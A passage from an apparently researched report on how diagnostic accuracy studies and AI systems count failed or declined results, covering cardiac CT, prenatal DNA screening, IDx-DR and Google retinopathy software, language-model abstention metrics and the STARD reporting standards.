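| 10% of diseased, 20% of healthy | −0.1% | −12.3% | −0.1% | −22.3% | +3.1% |
| 20% of diseased, 10% of healthy | −0.1% | −21.0% | 0.0% | −10.6% | −3.7% |

When 10% of tests failed in each group, counting failures as errors gave a sensitivity of about 0.61 instead of 0.70 and a specificity of about 0.79 instead of 0.90. In some settings, none of the 95% confidence intervals from this method contained the true value.

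Most of the gap between these numbers follows from how sensitivity is defined. If 10% of the people with the disease have a failed test and each failure counts as a miss, sensitivity has to fall from 0.70 to 0.63. The rest of the drop probably comes from how the statistical model averages over studies. The simulation treats 0.70, the sensitivity of a test that never fails, as the true value. For someone who wanted to know what share of people with the disease the test detects, the true value would be 0.63, and leaving out the failures would be the biased method, with an estimate 11% too high.

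For the 26 heart-scan studies, Ma and colleagues also built a model that estimates sensitivity and specificity from the readable scans, and the frequency of disease from all patients. It gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, almost the same as leaving out the unreadable scans and well above the 91.7% and 76.2% from counting them as errors. Both the model and leaving the scans out rely on the assumption that a scan's chance of being unreadable depends only on whether the patient has the disease, so their close agreement is not independent support for leaving the scans out.

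The model does correct the frequency of disease, which is 49.3% among patients with readable scans and 47.8% among all patients. This lowers the positive predictive value from 88.4% to 87.8%. The uncorrected value applies to a patient who already has a readable scan, and the corrected value describes a scan that always works, so which is better depends on the question being asked. The difference is trivial here, but in the middle row of the made-up example the two values were 60% and 67%.

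The argument has a further weakness. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance of a missing value depends only on things the researchers recorded. Ma and colleagues define the term this way and mention patient characteristics as well as disease status, but their result holds only if the chance depends on disease status alone. Suppose that obesity makes an ultrasound image more likely to fail, and more likely to mislead when it succeeds. If the researchers recorded each patient's weight, the data are still missing at random, and a suitable method could correct for the missing images. Simply dropping the failed images, however, would exclude obese patients more often than others and overstate the test's accuracy.

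In a 2025 simulation of this wider case, Stahlmann, Kellerhuis and colleagues compared leaving out missing results with seven methods that estimate or reweight them, across 729 combinations of sample size, disease frequency, accuracy and pattern of failure. Most methods did well when few results were missing. Every method was biased when the chance of a result being missing depended on the result itself and the recorded characteristics were only weakly related to the test. For small samples, the researchers recommend leaving out the missing results and discussing the limitations, since nothing else worked better. Ma and colleagues endorsed leaving them out more strongly.

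Ma and colleagues also misstate the intention-to-diagnose rule in one sentence, describing it as counting diseased patients with failed tests as false positives and healthy ones as false negatives. A diseased patient can't be a false positive. The correct rule counts the diseased patients as false negatives and the healthy ones as false positives. It appears later in the same section of their paper and in the review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*.

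Five years after the critique, Haase and colleagues counted indeterminate results as errors and called this a "worst case scenario", which is a fair name for it. If the aim is to estimate the accuracy of a test that always gives a result, the rule gives a lower bound, because the missing results can't have been worse than all wrong.

### What each rule estimates

Much of this disagreement goes away once researchers state which quantity they want. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) applies a concept from drug trials, the estimand, which is a precise definition of the quantity a study sets out to estimate. Regulators' guidance for drug trials has used the concept since 2019. Fierenz and colleagues say that the definition for a diagnostic study has to include what happens to the result when something interferes with the test.

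Their worked example is a CT scan for lung cancer, with invented numbers. Of 200 patients, 40 have cancer, and some patients cough during the scan, which blurs the image.

| Rule for patients who cough | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the blurred image anyway | 28/40 = 70% | 144/160 = 90% |
| Leave these patients out | 12/16 = 75% | 110/120 = 92% |
| Estimate what a clear image would have shown | 30/40 = 75% | 147/160 = 92% |
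| Count coughing as a positive result | 36/40 = 90% | 110/160 = 69% |
| Count every blurred scan as wrong | 12/40 = 30% | 110/160 = 69% |

Sensitivity ranges from 30% to 90% across the rows, with the same patients and the same scanner, and none of the rows is wrong. Leaving out the patients who cough gives the scan's sensitivity in people who can keep still. Estimating what a clear image would have shown gives the sensitivity of a hypothetical scan that coughing doesn't disturb. These two rows agree because Fierenz and colleagues assumed that coughing occurs at random, which Ma and colleagues' argument also requires. If coughing were more common in patients whose tumours are hard to see, the two rows would differ.

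The bottom row is harsh for a different reason. It counts all 24 blurred scans from cancer patients as errors, even though radiologists read 16 of them correctly. Counting failures as errors makes more sense when a failure gives the doctor no useful information.

How to treat failed tests depends on which of the three quantities a study measures. Leaving failures out is right, and needs no assumption, if the study measures how accurate the test is when it works and readers know how often it works. Counting failures as errors is right if the study measures the share of patients who get a correct result. Estimating how accurate the test would be if it never failed requires evidence about why tests failed, and Fierenz and colleagues warn that this hypothetical has to make clinical sense. Otherwise the study measures an accuracy that no hospital could achieve.

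A study can also use different rules for different causes of indeterminate results. In the same example, Fierenz and colleagues restrict the study to patients who can breathe rhythmically, count a scan as positive if breathlessness or coughing cuts it short, and estimate the missing result for patients who stop because of claustrophobia. The last two rules differ because breathlessness may be a sign of lung cancer, while claustrophobia has nothing to do with the lungs. Fierenz and colleagues want researchers to make these choices while planning the study, which also removes the temptation to choose the rule that gives the best figure.

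Shinkins and colleagues similarly argue, from clinical practice, that the analysis should follow what doctors will do with the patient. They accept leaving out five technical failures in the bladder-scan study because the failures were unrelated to cancer and the researchers reported their number and causes. Ma and colleagues add that ignoring a failed test is appropriate if doctors repeat the test and get a result. The patient then has a result to count, but accuracy figures don't show the delay.

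### Checking the assumption in two kinds of test

On CT scanners with at least 64 rows of detectors, heart scans are unreadable for about 2.5% of people with narrowed arteries and about 7.5% of people without them, so the failures aren't purely random. An unreadable scan is weak evidence against narrowed arteries, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.4. A patient with a 50% chance of disease before the scan would have a chance of about 30% after an unreadable result.

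Unequal rates are compatible with Ma and colleagues' assumption, which allows failure to depend on disease status. They would be a problem only if the unreadable scans, had they been readable, would have been wrong more often than the others. That seems likely to some extent, because calcium and a fast heartbeat are matters of degree, and a patient with slightly less calcium may get a scan that is readable but hard to interpret. The results can't confirm this, but they limit how much it could matter. Across the 26 studies, counting every unreadable scan as wrong gives a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of about 76%, and counting every one as right gives 98.1% and about 89%. The sensitivity and specificity of a scan that never failed would lie between these figures, apart from sampling error.

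The ranges shrink as scanners improve. If scans fail in 2.5% of people with the disease and 7.5% of people without it, counting failures as errors lowers sensitivity by only 2.5% of its value and specificity by 7.5% of its value.

Prenatal DNA tests are a harder case. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, and laboratories can count them to screen for trisomies, disorders such as Down's syndrome (trisomy 21) in which the fetus has three copies of a chromosome instead of two. *Cell-free DNA analysis for noninvasive examination of trisomy* (Norton et al., 2015) reports a study of this screening at 35 centres. The test identified all 38 cases of trisomy 21 and gave 9 false positives among 15,841 women.

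Those figures left out 488 women whose tests gave no usable result. In *Cell-free DNA Analysis for Noninvasive Examination of Trisomy*, correspondence about the study of the same title, Smith-Bindman, Miglioretti and colleagues (2015) objected that 2.7% of these women had a pregnancy with an abnormal number of chromosomes, compared with 0.4% of the whole cohort. The percentages imply about 13 affected pregnancies among the 488 women and about 65 in the cohort, so roughly a fifth of the affected pregnancies were among the 3% of women without a result. A failed test had a likelihood ratio of about 7, stronger evidence of a disorder than many positive results in other kinds of test.

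The 13 include disorders other than trisomy 21, so they don't show how much too high the 100% detection rate for that condition was. They do show that a woman with a failed test was in a very different position from a woman with a negative one. According to *Follow-up in Patients With Non-invasive Prenatal Screening Failures*, two American professional bodies for obstetricians regard women with failed tests as at increased risk and suggest genetic counselling and further diagnostic tests. In practice, doctors respond to a failure much as they would to a positive result, so a study that follows clinical use would count a failure as a positive.

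Biology explains why the failures are not random. Tests fail mostly because the fetal fraction, the share of DNA fragments that comes from the pregnancy, is too low. Several laboratories require at least 4%. *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing Using Cell Free DNA in Maternal Plasma* links low fractions to small placentas, which are more common in trisomy 18, trisomy 13 and one form of triploidy (a complete extra set of chromosomes). It roughly estimates that the fraction is below 4% in nearly 5% of pregnancies with normal chromosomes and in a substantially higher share of those with trisomy 18 or 13.

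The failures described so far depend on disease status, which Ma and colleagues' argument allows. But the fetal fraction also determines how easy a trisomy is to detect. *Lipid Metabolism Affects Fetal Fraction and Screen Failures in Non-invasive Prenatal Testing* explains that an extra chromosome raises the amount of DNA from that chromosome by half the fetal fraction. The laboratory has to detect a rise of 5% when the fetal fraction is 10%, but only 2% when it is 4%. Among affected pregnancies, the samples that fail are therefore the ones in which the test was most likely to miss the disorder. This is Begg's most troublesome pattern, and leaving out the failures should overstate sensitivity.

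One laboratory's data allow an estimate of the size of this effect, because its test reports a result even when the fetal fraction is low. *Clinical experience across the fetal‐fraction spectrum of a non‐invasive prenatal screening approach* (Hancock, Ben‐Shachar and colleagues, 2020) describes 58,105 pregnancies, of which 58,048 (99.9%) got a result. *Lipid Metabolism* gives the detection rate for trisomy 21 in a study of 58,048 women as 357 of 358, or 99.7%. Thirteen of the affected pregnancies had a fetal fraction below 4%, and detection falls to 96.4% if those count as failures. These percentages are consistent with the test having detected 12 of the 13 and all 345 of the others.

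| Rule for the 13 low-fraction cases | Detection of trisomy 21 |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 345/345 = 100% |
| Use the results the test gave | 357/358 = 99.7% |
| Count them as errors | 345/358 = 96.4% |

As the biology predicts, leaving out the low-fraction cases overstates the test's ability to detect trisomy 21, but only by 0.3 points. Counting them as errors understates it by 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues would be nearly right about that ability. But 96.4% is the correct figure for a clinic whose laboratory withholds results below 4%, because affected women with low fractions would not get a positive result there.

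One missed case is very little evidence for this comparison. Hancock and colleagues also work for the company behind the test, and they sought pregnancy outcomes for only 18% of the women with negative results. They adjusted for this, but the number of missed cases is less certain than "357 of 358" suggests.

Failure rates also vary widely between laboratories. *First‐Trimester Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Common Trisomies Using Rolling‐Circle Amplification* cites rates of 0.7% to 6.6% for sequencing-based tests and reports 1.47% for its own method (40 of 2,729 pregnancies). The failures were associated with increased fluid at the back of the fetal neck, a warning sign measured in standard screening, but the study advises caution in interpreting them because there were only 40. If a test detected every affected pregnancy for which it gave a result, and failed equally often in affected and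 unaffected pregnancies, failure rates of 1%, 5% and 10% would lower detection across the population to 99%, 95% and 90%. Detection would be lower still if the test failed more often in affected pregnancies.

### Making a model answer

For language models, the three rows of the prenatal table correspond to accuracy on answered questions, forced-answer accuracy and the overall correct rate.

Let *c* be coverage, *A* the accuracy on answered questions, and *B* the share of declined questions that the model gets right when forced to answer them. Forced-answer accuracy *F* is the average of *A* and *B*, weighted by coverage:

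*F* = *cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*

Subtracting this from *A* gives the amount by which leaving out abstentions overstates forced-answer accuracy:

*A* − *F* = (1 − *c*)(*A* − *B*)

The difference is zero only if the model answers everything or if *A* equals *B*, meaning the model would have been right as often on the questions it declined as on the ones it answered. In the second case, leaving out abstentions is harmless, but the abstentions protect against error no better than declining questions at random. A model that abstains for good reason has a *B* below *A*, so its accuracy on answered questions is higher than its forced-answer accuracy. For a given coverage and forced-answer accuracy, the better the model chooses which questions to decline, the larger this gap is.

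Counting abstentions as errors, by contrast, understates forced-answer accuracy (*F*) unless the model would have got every declined question wrong. It gives an overall correct rate of *cA*, which is lower than *F* by (1 − *c*)*B*. *F* therefore lies between *cA* and *A* for any model that would be less accurate on the questions it declines than on those it answers.

The example of the imaginary developer with a loose and a strict confidence threshold shows how far apart the figures can be. Forced-answer accuracy on the 100 questions was 70% at both thresholds.

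| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions declined | 20 | 60 |
| Right when forced to answer them | 6 (30%) | 32 (53%) |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 80% | 95% |
| Overstatement if abstentions are left out | 10 points | 25 points |
| Overall correct rate | 64% | 38% |
| Understatement if abstentions count as errors | 6 points | 32 points |

At the strict setting, more than half of the withheld answers were right. Readers need the forced answers to see this, because they can't work it out from the 95% and 38% figures, even with coverage published alongside them.

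Begg's three patterns apply to AI benchmarks with one change. Most benchmarks have no diseased and healthy groups, but they often have subjects or levels of difficulty, and a model may decline more questions in one group than in another. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which the model would get 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it would get 50 right. Its forced-answer accuracy is 70%. If it declines 60 of the hard questions, chosen independently of whether it would get them right, it will get 110 of the remaining 140 right, or 79%. Its accuracy is still 90% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. A reader who has those two figures and the original number of questions in each group can recover the 70%.

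No such repair works when a system abstains because its confidence is low. The threshold is designed to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, so whether an answer is missing depends on whether it would have been right. Medical researchers have to worry that their missing results follow this pattern, but any confidence threshold that works guarantees it. The argument that Ma and colleagues make for leaving out failures therefore can't apply here. It is more plausible for server errors that occur at random, and possibly for some policy refusals.

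Developers don't need any of these assumptions, because they can measure *B*. If the system produces an answer and then withholds it, the evaluator only has to mark that answer. If the model declines to answer, the evaluator can ask again and require an answer. An obstetrician who wants the equivalent has to find a laboratory with a different test, and a cardiologist with an unreadable scan has to send the patient for another procedure. That procedure shows whether the arteries are narrowed, but not what the radiologist would have concluded from a clear image.

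The formula for *F* assumes that the model's answers to the other questions stay the same. An instruction to answer everything may change those too, so it is safer to force answers only to the declined questions and keep the original answers to the rest. The model may still decline a few, as GPT-5 did with 10 of the 260 questions it was told to guess at in *JMed48k*, the Japanese licensing benchmark. Evaluators can then calculate the result twice, as in the heart-scan studies, counting all the remaining questions as wrong and then all of them as right. With 10 questions out of 260, the two values of *B* differ by less than 4 points.

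Blind guessing on multiple-choice questions also yields a *B* above zero, about 20% with five options. The forced answers in *JMed48k* scored only slightly above that. On the same kind of test, a *B* of 53%, as at the strict threshold above, would indicate that the system was abstaining on many questions it could answer.

Unanswerable questions have to stay out of the accuracy calculation, because forcing a model to name a dose for a dog of unknown weight doesn't measure what it knows. Abstentions on these questions need a separate count.

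## How have medical AI systems that can decline a case reported their accuracy?

For most of these systems, the reported accuracy covers only the cases they answered, and the share they declined is reported separately or not at all. The best-documented examples screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff photograph the back of the eye, and the software either gives a result or rejects the photographs as ungradable. In one carefully run trial, counting the rejected patients as errors lowers sensitivity by about 4 percentage points. In a hospital that allowed only one attempt per patient, including patients without a result lowered the software's agreement with doctors by 20 percentage points.

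### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to diagnose without a doctor interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR at ten primary care practices on adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The system's maker funded the trial. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. IDx-DR checked whether the pictures were good enough and then looked for retinopathy that was more than mild. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider pictures and extra scans of the same eyes, and expert graders read them.

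| Stage | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| Had a reference grading | 852 |
| Also had a verdict from IDx-DR | 819 |

Among these 819 people, IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 cases of disease and cleared 556 of 621 people without it. The headline sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% differ slightly from these raw counts because they come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. Abràmoff and colleagues also gave coverage as a third headline figure, which they called "imageability". It was 96.1% (819 of 852).

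They reported that 10 of the 33 people IDx-DR declined had the disease, so anyone can recount the results.

| Rule for the 33 declined patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Count them as errors | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Count them as positive | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

Under the error rule, sensitivity would have fallen below the trial's goal of 85%. The system would still have passed the formal statistical test, which only required ruling out a sensitivity under 75%.

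The bottom row is closest to what should happen in a clinic. According to the label warnings in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, an online copy of the FDA's decision summary, staff should retest a patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist if the test gives no result. A declined patient who is referred gets the same examination as one with a positive result. Referring the declined patients sends 23 more people without the disease to a specialist.

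In the trial report's "worst case" analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 people who had no reference grading, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. The analysis leaves out the 33 people without a verdict, so it is not an intention-to-diagnose analysis, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

The FDA's summary gives the same two percentages under a different assumption, that 35 people lacked a reference grading and all of them had the disease. It also gives the number of patients with inadequate photographs as 33 in one place and 38 in another. With 38, coverage would be 819 of 857, or 95.6%. The discrepancy hardly matters here, but it shows that even a regulator can report these patients inconsistently.

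The declined patients were not a random group. Of the 73 people who completed the trial but were left out of the analysis for either reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of those analysed. Retinopathy was only slightly more common among the 33 patients the system declined (30%) than among the 819 analysed (24%), so a refusal by itself was weak evidence of disease.

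Later accounts often left out the coverage figure. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported the sensitivity and specificity as results from "more than 900 adults", although they came from 819. It also described two possible outputs, when there are three. The review *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives the sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) without the coverage figure.

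The FDA's rules for this type of device don't prevent this. They require testing of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values "across the range of available device outcomes", but they don't mention the share of patients who get a result. The company went somewhat further than these rules when it re-tested a later version on the same trial's patients. "Diagnosability" was one of the main endpoints, alongside sensitivity and specificity, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

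### The same system with one attempt

The trial reached 96.1% coverage by allowing staff up to six attempts to image each participant. Only 64.7% of participants completed the imaging at the first attempt. After three failed attempts, staff could widen the participant's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. The drops were needed for 23.6% of participants.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system without those extra steps on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. They used no eye drops and made no second submission after IDx-DR rejected a set of photographs. Examiners could not get a full set for 92 patients, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 228. The remaining 555 patients (63.4%) received a verdict. That share is close to the first-attempt rate in the American trial, but the patients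 and procedures differed, so the match may be partly luck.

Here IDx-DR sorted patients into four grades of severity, and an eye doctor examined each patient through widened pupils. The two agreed exactly on 54.2% of patients to whom IDx-DR gave a verdict, but on only 34.2% of all patients the doctors examined. Exact agreement on four grades is a harder test than the yes-or-no question in the American trial, so the 54.2% is not comparable with that trial's accuracy. Most disagreements were cautious, with IDx-DR overstating severity in 41.0% of patients with a verdict and understating it in 4.8%.

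For severe retinopathy, missing results were a bigger problem than wrong ones. Sensitivity was 94.4% among patients who received a result. But examiners failed to get a full set of photographs from about a third of patients with severe retinopathy in at least one eye, compared with a tenth of all patients. Older patients and those with narrow pupils were also harder to photograph.

Coverage also depended on the operator. On one trainee's first day, IDx-DR rejected 46.9% of the photographs. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a break of more than six months it rejected 18.8%. A developer who reports a single coverage figure for such a system also needs to say who took the photographs and how many attempts they had.

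Including every patient can raise the score. Hunfeld and colleagues also asked eye doctors to grade the photographs that IDx-DR had received. Agreement between the doctors and the software was 51.4% where both could read the images, but 60.5% when the unreadable ones were included, probably because the second figure counts a match when both call a photograph unreadable. Those matches are useful evidence that the rejections were reasonable, but they don't show whether the diagnoses were correct, and the patients concerned still have no result.

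### Google's system in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used Google's retinopathy system. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, which the software was meant to give within ten minutes.

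According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, Google's system detected retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy before the study. In the clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

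If the system rejected a patient's photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, a considerable burden for anyone who lacked a car or could not easily take time off work. The patient also lost the system's main advantage, an immediate answer. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and some were frustrated because they thought the photographs showed a healthy eye and the extra appointment was unnecessary.

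An earlier laboratory test of the system could not have revealed this problem, because all 25,326 images, taken from Thailand's national screening programme, were gradable. The test measured how well the software reads good photographs, but not how often a busy clinic will produce them. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the system's quality threshold and the photographs that clinics with limited resources can take. The threshold protects measured accuracy but leaves patients whose photographs fall below it without a result from the system.

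A later, larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor vision or ungradable images. The abstract does not break down referrals by reason, so it does not show how many were due to refusals alone. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

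### What recent studies do with ungradable photographs

A review of AI systems for retinopathy, summarised by Eyes On Eyecare (2025), found that studies had no standard definition of an ungradable image, counted such images inconsistently, and often did not explain how the AI had handled them. Without agreed definitions, nobody can reliably say what share of all studies excludes these images.

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, calculated accuracy only from photographs with the highest of three quality grades. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, a study of a system called EyeArt, also left out unusable photographs, but only 4 of 1,996, so the omission could hardly have changed its results.

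The omission matters more in a study of Google's system, which has screened more than 600,000 people in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient. The software rejected 20.9% of them and a panel of eye doctors found 13.1% ungradable, so the software rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors could read. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality threshold to favour diagnostic accuracy.

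On gradable photographs, the software's sensitivity for the two most serious stages of retinopathy was 97.0%. The doctors found 146 such cases in the sample, and the software gave 4 of them too mild a grade. Four misses at 97.0% sensitivity imply that the software graded about 133 of these cases and rejected the photographs of roughly 13 patients. If those rejections count as errors, sensitivity is about 88%.

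Brant and colleagues report that the system missed none of the 146 in the clinically important sense, because the clinics referred everyone with an ungradable eye and the 4 undergraded patients still had a grade high enough for referral. This is a fair way to count, and it treats refusals as positive. But it assumes that referral leads to diagnosis, and the software rejected more photographs (947) than it graded as moderate or worse retinopathy (674). Some of the rejected photographs may have been successfully retaken, in which case fewer patients would have needed a referral for an ungradable eye.

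A system can also err by rejecting too few photographs. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested RetinaLyze at ten Danish practices. The system can return "insufficient image quality" but never did, although two human checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. The paper reports results with and without those images.

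| | All 336 images | Without 62 poor images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 14/19 = 73.7% | 12/15 = 80.0% |
| Specificity | 286/317 = 90.2% | 230/259 = 88.8% |
| Correct verdicts | 300/336 = 89.3% | 242/274 = 88.3% |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the poor images included. The software looks for red spots on the retina, and it found none in 58 of the 62 poor images. Most of these results were correct, because 58 of the 62 eyes were healthy. But the software detected only 2 of the 4 diseased eyes. Four eyes are far too few for a firm estimate, though the example shows that a system can reach high coverage by clearing patients based on poor images.

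In the Indian study *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, one AI system graded 99.5% of 686 eyes. Human graders could not read 50 of those eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, and the system identified only 8% of the eyes they found ungradable. The system's coverage looks excellent only if it is reported without the human figure.

Researchers can also lose difficult cases when the reference standard can't classify them. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* drew on 6,904 photographs and left out those that a senior eye doctor could not label as positive or negative for the disease in question, 131 for age-related macular degeneration and 47 for diabetic retinopathy. Such exclusions are hard to avoid, because researchers can't score an answer without a reference label. But these were mostly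 borderline cases, on which any reader, human or machine, would probably have made more mistakes.

All these studies concern the eye. The size of the effect may differ for chest X-rays or pathology slides, where images can fail for other reasons.

### When a person takes the declined cases

When software declines a case, a person can still make the diagnosis. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a March review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on screening, examined a proposal to replace the first human grader in England with software. People would still read every set of images that the software marked as diseased or ungradable, plus a random 10% of those it cleared. Scotland already uses software to pass diseased or ungradable images to human graders.

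The accuracy of the whole arrangement then depends on the software, the people behind it and the route between them. Let *r* be the share of diseased patients whose images the software declines, *S* its sensitivity on the rest, *q* the share of declined patients who reach a specialist, and *H* the specialist's sensitivity on those patients. If the software's own verdicts stand, the sensitivity of the pathway is

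(1 − *r*)*S* + *rqH*

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom have sight-threatening disease, and the software declines 20% of people with the disease and 20% of those without it. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues provide realistic accuracies for this example. Their software had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, while the specialists who checked the same photographs had 84.8% sensitivity.

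The software returns a result for 800 of the people with the disease and detects 731 of them. It also wrongly flags 331 of 7,200 healthy people. The other 200 people with the disease are among the 2,000 it declined, and what happens to them depends on how many see a specialist. MDedge, a medical news site, reports a study of retinal photography in which follow-up rates were 58% for patients from primary care and 80% for those from specialist clinics. The table uses both rates.

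| Declined patients who see a specialist | Cases found by software | Cases found by specialist | Sensitivity of the pathway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 731 | 170 | 90% |
| 80% | 731 | 136 | 87% |
| 58% | 731 | 98 | 83% |
| None | 731 | 0 | 73% |

The software's reported sensitivity is 91.4% in every row. The bottom row gives the intention-to-diagnose figure, which applies only if nobody follows up the cases the software declines.

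Reported accuracy also leaves out workload. This programme would send 3,062 people to specialists, 1,062 with positive results and 2,000 whose cases the software declined. Declined cases would make up almost two-thirds of the specialists' work, and 1,800 of those 2,000 people would be healthy. If the queue grew long enough, fewer patients would attend, and tired or hurried specialists might miss more disease.

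The specialist's accuracy is also uncertain. The 84.8% comes from reading photographs in general, and accuracy may be lower on the declined patients, who are the difficult ones. But a specialist who examines the eye directly may do better than one who reads a photograph. Reporting the pathway's accuracy honestly requires measuring the specialist's accuracy on the declined cases.

The example also shows why a threshold that improves reported accuracy can make screening worse. Suppose the developer relaxes the quality check so that the software declines 10% of patients instead of 20%, and the software detects 70% of the disease in the poorer photographs it now accepts. Its reported sensitivity falls from 91.4% to 89.0%.

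| Declined patients who see a specialist | Pathway sensitivity, strict check | Pathway sensitivity, relaxed check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| 58% | 83.0% | 85.0% |

If every declined patient sees a specialist, the strict check finds more disease, but if only 58% do, the relaxed check finds more. Declining a photograph finds more disease only if *qH*, the chance that a declined patient with disease sees a specialist who detects it, is higher than the software's sensitivity on such photographs. Here that requires about 83% of declined patients to attend. False alarms also matter, since the software may raise more of them on poor photographs. So does what patients are left believing, because someone whose disease is missed goes home thinking their eyes are healthy, whereas a declined patient at least knows that the test failed.

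There is little evidence from real programmes. The review for the UK National Screening Committee found that most systems were as good as human graders at finding more severe disease but worse at recognising healthy eyes, which means more work for the next grader. It also said that more referrals might change how that grader behaves. The studies of wider effects came from Spain and the United States, and the reviewers could not be sure that the results would hold in Britain. They found no British study of cost-effectiveness, and suggested that the health service test the better systems in practice and measure their effects on patients, staff and costs.

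## What do medical reporting standards require, and do researchers comply?

The main standard requires researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results, but not how many there were. Most studies don't comply. Compliance was 35% in the largest survey, and 28% and 10% in two later audits. A 2025 version for AI systems keeps the same wording.

The standard is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist of what a published accuracy study should contain. A group of researchers and journal editors first published it in 2003. Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, reported that more than 200 journals had adopted it. STARD governs what authors tell readers, not how they run or analyse a study. An author can therefore drop every indeterminate result and still comply with the rule on handling such results by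 disclosing the omission.

### How the rule changed

Two of the 25 items on the 2003 list dealt with indeterminate results. Under item 22, authors were to report how they had handled indeterminate results, missing responses and outliers. Under item 19, they were to provide a table of the index test's results against those of the reference standard, including indeterminate and missing results. Authors who followed both items would have published roughly the three-row table that Simel and colleagues had proposed in 1987.

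The list changed in 2015. Korevaar and colleagues describe two surveys of an 85-member group. More than three-quarters of respondents to the first survey wanted to modify both items. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) contains the resulting list of 30 items.

| Subject | STARD 2003 | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handling of indeterminate results | Item 22, for the index test | Item 15, for the index test or the reference standard | Item 19, same wording as 2015 |
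| Handling of missing results | Also in item 22 | Item 16 | Item 20, same wording as 2015 |
| Cross-tabulation | Item 19, including indeterminate and missing results | Item 23, with no mention of either | Item 30, same wording as 2015 |
| Flow diagram | Strongly recommended | Item 19, expected in every report | Item 24, same wording as 2015 |

The revision strengthened the rule by giving missing results their own item and requiring authors to address indeterminate reference standard results as well. But it removed the words that put indeterminate results in the cross-tabulation. That item now requires only a table of the index test's results, or their distribution, against those of the reference standard. A careful author would still include every category, but an ordinary 2×2 table seems to satisfy the wording.

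Item 15 reads "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled". The official commentary, *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016), says researchers may ignore indeterminate results, report them but leave them out of the accuracy figures, treat them as a separate category, or count them all as wrong or all as right. It calls the frequency of indeterminate results an important indicator of whether a test is feasible, and encourages researchers to report it, with reasons. This recommendation isn't in the one-page checklist, so researchers who use only the checklist won't see it.

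Even the commentary's model answer for item 15, taken from a study of appendicitis in children, omits the number of indeterminate results. It includes only the method, which was to count them as false positives or false negatives. The model answer for item 16, on missing data, is more complete because it includes both the method and the number of blood vessels with missing results (one for one test and two for the other). The EQUATOR Network's current guidance page still uses the same wording and example for item 15.

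The flow diagram partly makes up for this. It shows how many people were eligible, how many had each test and how many dropped out at each stage. STARD's model diagram has a separate branch for inconclusive index test results and ends with the number of people in each branch who did and did not have the disease. A completed diagram therefore gives the same counts as the full table. But many authors draw a simpler diagram that ends with the number of patients in the analysis.

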